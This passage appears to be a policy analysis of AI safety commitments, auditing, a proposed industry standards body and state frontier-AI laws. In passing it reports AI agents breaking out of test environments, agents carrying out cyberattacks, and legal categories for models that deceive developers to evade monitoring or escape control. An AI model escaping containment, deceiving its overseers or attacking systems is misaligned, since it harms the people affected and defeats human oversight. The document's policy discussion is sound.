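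Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for independent assessments but does not define independence or say who is qualified to do them. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a lab's safety controls and then reports favourably on them. One lab could keep its promise with an audit like this, and another with a six-month assessment by a team that had no other business with it. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on their work.

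Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules requiring accredited assessors would bring her company business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by another auditor, acknowledges a similar interest, arguing that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut.

The argument is still good. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000, and both satisfy the Accord, a company under pressure to cut costs has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one. Careful auditors would then lose work or lower their standards. Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for small developers, which requiring elaborate accreditation could easily do.

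The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the same freedom as a strength because labs can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It argues that licensing tends to be slow and to protect the firms that already have licences. That is a real danger in a field with so few qualified evaluators. But a short list of disqualifying conflicts of interest, such as having built the controls under review, would exclude the worst cases without creating a licensing office.

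### When a broken promise becomes deception

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. The Cato Institute argues that it may have legal force anyway, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish labs that break a public commitment.

The power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under a policy statement of 1983, it must show that:

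- the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead;
- customers who were acting reasonably would have been misled;
- the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

The FTC would have a fairly strong case against a lab that told customers in January that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had hired nobody. A reasonable customer would believe the claim, and a bank might choose the lab's model because of it. The case would be much weaker against a lab that called its controls "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. The FTC might also struggle to show that ordinary customers choose a chatbot based on how well its developer guards against bioweapons. Consumer protection law works least well when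 the people at risk are not the customers, as Segerson's model would predict.

A company can also break a promise without deceiving anyone. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or if it still claims to be keeping it after it has stopped. A lab that announced on 30 December that it needed until March to find an auditor would miss the deadline without misleading anyone. Similarly, Anthropic openly explained why it had dropped its pledge to pause, which would make a deception case over that change difficult. Section 5 therefore gives companies a good reason to be honest about their safety work, but also a reason to promise less.

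The FTC's usual remedy is weak because the agency can't impose a fine in most first cases of deception. It can order the company to stop making the false claim, which the company can sometimes do by withdrawing the promise. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's quickest way of recovering customers' money through the courts. The FTC can still use a slower process, but it must then show that the conduct was plainly dishonest or fraudulent.

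Fines become possible if the company violates the FTC's order, and they can be very large. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order also required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments, so the FTC can demand more than an end to false claims. But the fine came seven years after the order, and an AI lab can release many models in that time.

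A lab that could save $5 million by skipping a proper audit might estimate the chance of an FTC case at 10% and the cost of a first order at $20 million, including lawyers and bad publicity. The expected cost of breaking its promise would then be $2 million, so skipping the audit would save it $3 million on average. The threat of an FTC case is a stronger deterrent for a company that is already under an order or has a lot to lose from scandal.

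The FTC must also be willing to act. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Courts may put more pressure on companies. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its IPO prospectus. An audit report that a lab had ignored would be useful evidence for someone suing the lab.

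The Cato Institute worries that the government might overreach. The Accord doesn't set out which sanctions officials may use, and the administration had already applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Cato asks whether a lab with a clean audit would be safe from such treatment, and nothing in the Accord protects it. The government can therefore use export controls, which are quick and powerful, even against a company that has kept its promises, while its legal tool for punishing broken promises is slow and fairly weak.

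### The plan for a standards authority

A common standards body could fill some of the Accord's gaps. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He thought it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract good researchers and pay for computing.

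The White House considered giving such a body federal oversight, as the three companies had first wanted, and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. The fullest account is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays reporting by The Information. It attributes the stalling to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

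The companies are now planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December, so its design is provisional.

李 lists four main tasks for SAFA: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, working out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The last two would make the Accord stronger. If SAFA decided that "robust" monitoring means reviewing at least half of an agent's activity, an auditor could fail a lab that reviewed 1%. The FTC could also more easily pursue a lab that falsely claimed to meet the standard. A list of certified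 auditors would meet much of Desai's objection.

The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its tests with others. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders have similar doubts about CAISI's technical expertise, but Davis Wright Tremaine points to a significant concentration of expertise there. CAISI's team could be expert and still too small. But if it lacks money, Congress could give it more, whereas the labs' proposal would leave the government dependent on tests that the industry controls.

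Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that SAFA is not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, although its standards might apply to them once their models are capable enough. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. SAFA could therefore begin with the three companies that already do best in most safety rankings, while leaving out some of the companies that most need a standard.

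The names under discussion show how hard it will be to keep SAFA independent. Candidates for the leading posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI policy, Arati Prabhakar, who directed Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. Some of these people had not yet heard from the working group. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but METR depends on the labs for access to their models, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for OpenAI while sitting on the board of its foundation.

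Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with these labs and has fewer resources, so expensive standards would hurt it whether or not they were justified. His concern is still reasonable. If SAFA required every member to run a test that cost $10 million, Google could easily afford it, while a small developer might have to give up.

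### How SAFA compares with FINRA

The labs are modeling the planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokers fund. But FINRA depends on a federal statute and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory basis | The Securities Exchange Act, under which FINRA registers with the SEC | None |
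| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public | Undecided, and no law would compel anyone to join |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC, for most changes, after public comment; the SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself | Nobody outside the industry |
| Inspections | Examines member firms and can demand records and testimony | Undecided whether it will test models |
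| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion of firms; individuals can lose the right to work in the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then to a federal court | Not announced |

The biggest difference between FINRA and SAFA is the effect of expulsion. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't go on selling shares to the public, so it has to take a warning seriously. A lab that SAFA expelled for hiding a failed test could keep selling its models, though it would lose some reputation and perhaps some cautious customers. It could also resign before being expelled and say that the standards had become unreasonable.

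The SEC's role matters for the cartel complaint because if large brokers wrote a rule that served mainly to drive out small ones, the small firms could object during the public comment period and the SEC could reject the rule. Cohere would have no such forum at SAFA. It could sue under antitrust law, but fear of such lawsuits might make SAFA reluctant to punish anyone. A statute could solve both problems by giving a public agency control over the rules and SAFA clear authority to enforce them.

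FINRA's history offers some support for starting with voluntary membership. Congress authorized brokers' associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year. Membership was optional at first, though members could offer each other better terms than outsiders got. Congress made it compulsory for most firms in 1983. A voluntary SAFA might develop the same way if Congress later gave it legal powers. But the brokers' association had a statute and a public supervisor from the beginning, so it is a precedent only for making membership compulsory in a body that is already supervised.

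Copying FINRA would not guarantee success either. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business they did not normally supervise. An AI standards body that examined only models on sale could likewise miss a dangerous model that a lab used in-house.

SAFA could still be useful without any of FINRA's powers. Shared methods for reporting incidents or testing for hacking ability would make labs easier to compare, and CAISI or a future regulator could adopt them. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body with overlapping aims, was more doubtful. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

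### Whether the Accord weakened the case for a federal law

If the Accord forestalled legislation, we would expect politicians to cite it as a reason to drop a bill, or a bill that was advancing before 29 September to stop soon afterwards.

Several proposals were under discussion before the Accord. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that came out in June, the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. By early August, Trahan was also sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier models. She argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". But Congress was moving slowly before the November elections, and Trump opposed new AI legislation.

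Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December. This is equally consistent with the forestalling theory and with the possibility that Congress would have done nothing anyway. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap while Congress remained at an impasse, which implies that the impasse came first.

The people involved gave different reasons for relying on voluntary action:

- Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. This comes closest to treating promises as a replacement for a law, but he had opposed AI rules before the companies signed.
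- The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technological progress had made the legislative ideas of an earlier House task force obsolete, and called consensus "elusive". In Duball's account he did not give the Accord as a reason for inaction.
- The Cato Institute wrote that enforceable public promises could ease some of the concerns "fueling calls for further AI regulation". It regards this as an advantage.
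- Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it "a start".

Cato's argument describes the same mechanism as Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, in which citizens stop asking for a law once companies do enough. The argument is evidence that a supporter of the Accord hoped for this effect, but not that it occurred. Cato also calls the commitment a "valuable building block" for regulating the industry and notes that bills in Congress take a similar approach to audits, so Cato sees some value in the Accord even if a law follows.

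Zuckerberg deserves some credit for accepting outside audits and for not presenting them as the final step. His company had also delayed a model over safety concerns that month. But he didn't say the next step should be a law, and he had just helped block a government-backed standards body. He seems to expect companies to improve their own controls.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects this approach. He said the risks could be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, because the public suffers the harm from their unsafe decisions. That may be too strong, since a competent audit could find a flaw that no law yet requires anyone to look for. But he is right that the Accord does not change the race. A signatory that delays a model to satisfy its auditor still loses customers to a company that hasn't signed. Cato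 concedes that a new lab could ignore the Accord and that courts might take years to treat it as an industry standard.

According to the bargaining models, the Accord was weak because Trump's opposition to legislation made a law unlikely, so companies had little reason to offer much. They may have signed mainly to calm customers and investors after the summer's hacking incidents, or to please a president who could restrict their products. On this view, the Accord did little to prevent a federal law in 2026, because one was already unlikely.

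The history of the standards body offers better evidence of delay. If 李's account is right, the White House would not act further until the companies agreed. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had to reach a consensus in an industry where Meta and Nvidia opposed the idea. In this case self-regulation did hold back a public body, although the government had insisted on self-regulation and the three companies had asked for something stronger.

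The Accord's effect on legislators may become clearer in 2027. Democrats won control of Congress in November, Federal News Network reported, and bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it just as the first deadlines under the Accord fall due, and Trump could veto it. A company that had hired a strong auditor could offer its contract as a model for the bill, or as evidence that the bill is unnecessary. A committee could also ask all six signatories what their auditors had found, but the four layers don't require the companies to tell anyone outside.

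## State laws that enforce company policies, and federal bids to displace them

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have. Under all three laws, each large developer writes its own safety policy, and the state can penalise developers that don't follow their policies. Promises that a company could once drop without legal consequences are therefore partly enforceable. But companies still decide most of what they promise, and Congress could override all three laws.

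### How SB 53 enforces a company's own policy

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have made the largest developers accept outside safety audits, build in an emergency shutdown and face clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency rather than giving the state control.

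The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including what safeguards it applies and how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models it uses in-house. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control,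 or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

For example, a lab might promise in its framework that outside testers will spend three weeks trying to bypass a model's safeguards before each release. SB 53 doesn't require three weeks of testing, or even outside testers. But if the lab releases the model after one week of testing, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework.

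The main deadlines are:

| Duty | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change to it, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from in-house use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it |
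| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the law also lets employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents sue a developer that retaliates against them. Their work puts them in a good position to know whether the company followed its framework.

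SB 53 offers some of the best direct evidence that voluntary commitments can help bring about a law. In its findings, the legislature described publishing safety frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" that major developers had established voluntarily, but said reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Legislators thus treated voluntary practice as a reason to legislate. Such findings are partly advocacy by a bill's supporters, but the text of the law supports them, since most of the ten topics it requires frameworks to cover were already common in company frameworks.

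The legislature copied only some of the voluntary commitments into SB 53. The law requires a company to describe its danger thresholds but, unlike the Seoul commitments, doesn't require it to stop if it can't keep a model's risks below them. Under the law, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in their disclosures.

Late amendments weakened the bill further. In July 2025 it still required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to let the auditing industry grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The amendments later removed this requirement. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections.

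The amendments also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Three of the four categories now require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A company might therefore not have to report a model that broke into another firm's computers but hurt nobody.

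### The incentive to promise less

California enforces companies' written commitments, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose a lab promises three weeks of testing but expects to break that promise twice a year, and the attorney general would catch half the violations. At the maximum penalty, the promise would cost the lab an average of $1 million a year. If its framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation.

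Raising the penalty wouldn't solve this problem. At the original maximum of $10 million, the same promise would cost the lab $10 million a year, giving it a stronger reason to keep the promise but also a stronger reason not to make it. Companies do sometimes respond by avoiding commitments, as Google did when it withdrew from the EU disinformation code's fact-checking commitments before they gained legal force.

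Several features of SB 53 limit the problem. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a framework omits one of the ten required topics, even if the company followed it perfectly. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Even a company with a vague framework would therefore have to reveal if it had done little testing.

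These limits work mostly through publicity. The law doesn't require a company's justification to be good, and the company can cover all ten topics in general language. It can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This makes it harder for a company to publish a weak framework and advertise strong protection. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement would have influenced a customer, a requirement that could be a serious obstacle for the Federal Trade Commission in a case about bioweapons.

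A company might also try to keep two documents, one with modest promises for the state and a more ambitious one that it calls voluntary. This may not work because the law broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which could include the ambitious document. No court has yet decided the question.

The small size of California's penalty also weakens the incentive to write a vague framework. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that sells in both places has more reason to worry about the EU, where the Code of Practice requires signatories to have a state-of-the-art framework. A vague framework written to avoid a California penalty could therefore cost the company more in Europe.

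It is too early to say which effect is larger. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks grew fuller as legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence against a general retreat. But a framework can become longer while containing fewer enforceable promises.

### Laws that add an outside check

SB 53 is difficult in practice for California's attorney general to enforce, because someone has to find out that a lab skipped a test. The newer state laws differ mainly in whether they require an outsider to check.

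New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes the voluntary practice of publishing safety policies mandatory. It also sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. It does not require an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates unsuccessfully pushed for one in both California and New York.

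Illinois was the first state to require audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from companies' own reports towards independent verification. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

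The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's thresholds and its ten topics. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

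The auditor then reports on whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Failing to have an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

These rules fill some of the gaps in the White House Accord. Its signatories promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires them, but the Accord doesn't define independence, so a lab could arguably hire an auditor that owned shares in the lab. The extra year gives labs and auditors a chance to practise, and a lab that chooses an auditor that also meets the Illinois conditions won't have to replace it in 2028. A joint investment such as Anthropic's with Accenture might raise the question of what counts as a financial interest.

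An Illinois audit still has the same main weakness as an audit under the Accord, because the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own plan. State officials also get the redacted report, so they may not be able to judge for themselves whether the plan was strict enough.

California has instead begun setting standards for AI auditors before requiring audits. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" under which the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according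 to CIO Dive.

Neither law requires frontier labs to be audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that the registry would help identify reliable auditors in case a future law required audits.

| Law | Voluntary practice it built on | What it added | Must an outsider check? | Maximum penalty for a large developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
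| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and model cards | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and model cards | Incident reports within 72 hours and a state oversight office | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Published frameworks and outside reviews | Annual audits, with rules on auditors' independence and access | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
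| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluations that labs arrange with private groups | State criteria for verifiers and a public registry of auditors | No | None for declining an audit |

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have made developers immune from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Somebody injured by a certified model might have had no way to recover damages, even if the certifier had missed an obvious flaw. A voluntary certificate would have replaced an existing legal duty, which is a more direct form of substitution than persuading legislators not to pass a new law. The version before the Assembly in June 2026 no longer offered immunity.

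In a letter on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations raised a reasonable objection to mandatory audits, saying that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the letter and concludes that the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle to requiring audits. Legislators had also removed audit requirements from bills on health care software and companion chatbots.

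The Chamber also opposed the June version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member state commission to write those standards. It argued that seven people couldn't know enough about every use of AI and that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or binding. These are reasonable objections to that commission, but if industry opposes audits because there are no standards and also opposes the body that would write them, audits can be delayed indefinitely. The signed laws weaken the argument that audits lack standards, since California must now publish criteria for auditors and verifiers.

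### What California's experts recommended

On 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider several measures from the bill he had vetoed. He also brought forward work on the two new laws. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

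The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would change the basic design of SB 53. The state would set baseline standards that all large developers had to meet, Random Lengths News reports. A lab could therefore no longer reduce its duties by writing a weaker framework. Independent organisations would test models against the standards throughout training, development and deployment.

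The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked expertise or independence. The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to labs instead of letting labs choose. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so that labs would keep working with them. METR takes no money from AI companies, so banning financial conflicts of interest would not remove this pressure. If the state assigned the auditor, a lab could not punish a critical report by choosing another auditor the following year.

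California's proposal would also require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In Illinois, the company redacts the report before sending it to officials.

The panel's most controversial proposal would let officials order a halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

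Other recommendations would restore protections that the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI.

None of this is law. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation. He had co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

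The summer's incidents influenced these proposals more than any voluntary commitment did. But evaluators' voluntary work gave the panel a clearer idea of what to require. For example, the disputes over access and redactions at OpenAI concerned many of the points that the panel wants the state to decide.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The three states' frontier AI laws matter beyond their borders because a developer usually sells the same model nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Newsom and Pritzker have presented their laws as filling a gap left by Congress. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

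In 2025, some Republicans in Congress proposed banning state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing the states' rules. They argued that inconsistent laws could make the country less competitive, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. House Republicans put the ban in President Trump's spending package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July, almost three months before Newsom signed SB 53. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed later that year.

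Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked White House officials to draft a federal statute that would override those laws.

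The order could not override a state law by itself. The administration needs a court to find that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law, or Congress to pass a statute. The administration could argue in court that California unlawfully burdens trade between states by setting rules that developers follow everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that affected pig farmers in other states, so a law's effects elsewhere are not enough to make it unconstitutional.

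Even an unsuccessful order can affect state legislation. A state that depends on federal broadband money might abandon a bill, or a legislator might write a weaker one to avoid a lawsuit. Someone who only counted new state laws could mistake this for preemption or for the effect of a company's promise that forestalled legislation.

### When a federal law would lower the total

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override state rules on the same subject. If it sets a minimum, developers must still meet any stricter state rules, so their duties can't fall. If it overrides state rules, developers have to meet only the federal rule, and their duties fall if that rule is weaker than the strictest state's.

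For example, Illinois will require one audit a year. If Congress set a minimum of one every two years, labs would still need an annual audit to comply with Illinois law. If the federal law overrode Illinois's, they would need an audit only every two years. If Congress required two audits a year, labs would need more audits than Illinois requires, whether or not the federal law overrode the state's.

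The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer complied with it. These audit requirements are stricter than those in Illinois's law in both frequency and scope.

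A federal statute modelled on voluntary practice is more likely to reduce the total number of binding duties on labs. Suppose Congress wrote the Accord's four layers into law and overrode state rules on the same subjects. Each lab would be legally required to monitor its models, hire an auditor and report to its board, all of which are voluntary under the Accord. But it could lose its duties in Illinois to publish the audit and in California to report incidents to the state, and so have fewer binding duties than before.

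One state's law on frontier models can benefit people in other states, because a lab that tests a model to satisfy Illinois has also tested the model it sells in Texas. The usual reply, that a federal law would at least cover the other 47 states, therefore matters less for frontier models than for a subject such as policing, where one state's law does nothing for people in another.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that is much more demanding than the Accord. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report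 it within 72 hours.

The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. In 2024 the company had argued that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but needed to be tried out first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with the government able to block models that failed high safety standards. Wildeford described a similar path from practice to law in aviation.

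The draft would let the government block a model in narrower circumstances than Amodei's comparison implies. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to show that its aircraft is safe before selling it.

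Anthropic has an interest in this limit, since the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two of its models out of public use in June. But requiring a judge's approval is also a sensible protection against a government that might use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes. California's panel instead chose to let officials act first, after which a court could review the order. That is faster if a model is already causing harm, but a mistaken order would do damage before a judge saw it.

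The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Its effect on the total would be mixed:

- It would add a power to halt a model that no state has today, and a duty on evaluators to report imminent dangers directly to the government.
- It might cover more companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they have too little revenue for the state laws to treat them as large.
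- It could replace Illinois's annual audit with a "regular" review. The June framework would have evaluators judge the rigour of a lab's risk report, which is more than Illinois requires, but a review every three years would be a poor exchange.
- It could prevent California from adopting much of what its experts have just recommended, including state-assigned auditors and reports within 48 hours.

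A federal law that displaces state laws could also block those that states would have passed later. Even if it were stricter than every state law when Congress passed it, it could leave regulation weaker three years later than if states had kept tightening their rules. Illinois added an audit requirement less than a year after California dropped one. Congress would have to update a federal law at a similar pace to keep up, and it has not yet passed one.

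A federal override could also leave fewer authorities able to enforce AI rules. Three state attorneys general will soon be able to enforce frontier AI laws, and California's has already sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If only a federal department could enforce the rules, a president who opposed them could make them ineffective by telling the department not to act.

There are good arguments for a single federal law. CAISI has testing expertise that a state agency would struggle to match, and federal officials can use classified information about weapons. A company that has to report the same incident to three states, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two, has less time to deal with the incident. But Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonised, so this burden is still fairly small. It would grow if California adopted its own standards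 and other states wrote different ones.

Congress might also be unable to pass any federal AI law unless it overrides state laws. Companies that would otherwise fight new federal duties may accept them in exchange for relief from state rules. The public gains from that trade only if the federal duties are worth more than the state rules it loses, including those that states would probably have passed later.

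### Accepting compliance with another regime

States can spare developers duplicate paperwork while keeping their own rules. California's 2025 expert report recommended leaving room for federal action that gives consumers "a comparable degree of protection", as Government Technology reported, and SB 53 does this for incident reports. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules. The state must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

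Illinois's clause is wider and can cover its whole Act, but its test is stricter. The federal regime must match the state's incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal law that copied SB 53 without adding audits would fail this test, so developers would still need the annual audit that Illinois requires.

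Both clauses let a company choose a federal standard, but prevent a weak one from lowering its duties. They also cover guidance documents, which companies are normally free to ignore. If CAISI published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents and California designated it, a developer that chose to follow the guidance and then missed one of its deadlines would violate California law. State law would make the voluntary federal standard binding on that developer, much as SB 53 does with a company's own framework.

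The Accord probably doesn't qualify, because it is a promise by companies rather than a federal law, regulation or guidance document. SAFA's standards wouldn't qualify either unless a federal agency adopted them. Neither state accepts compliance with the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice, though a company can use one sufficiently detailed framework for all of them.

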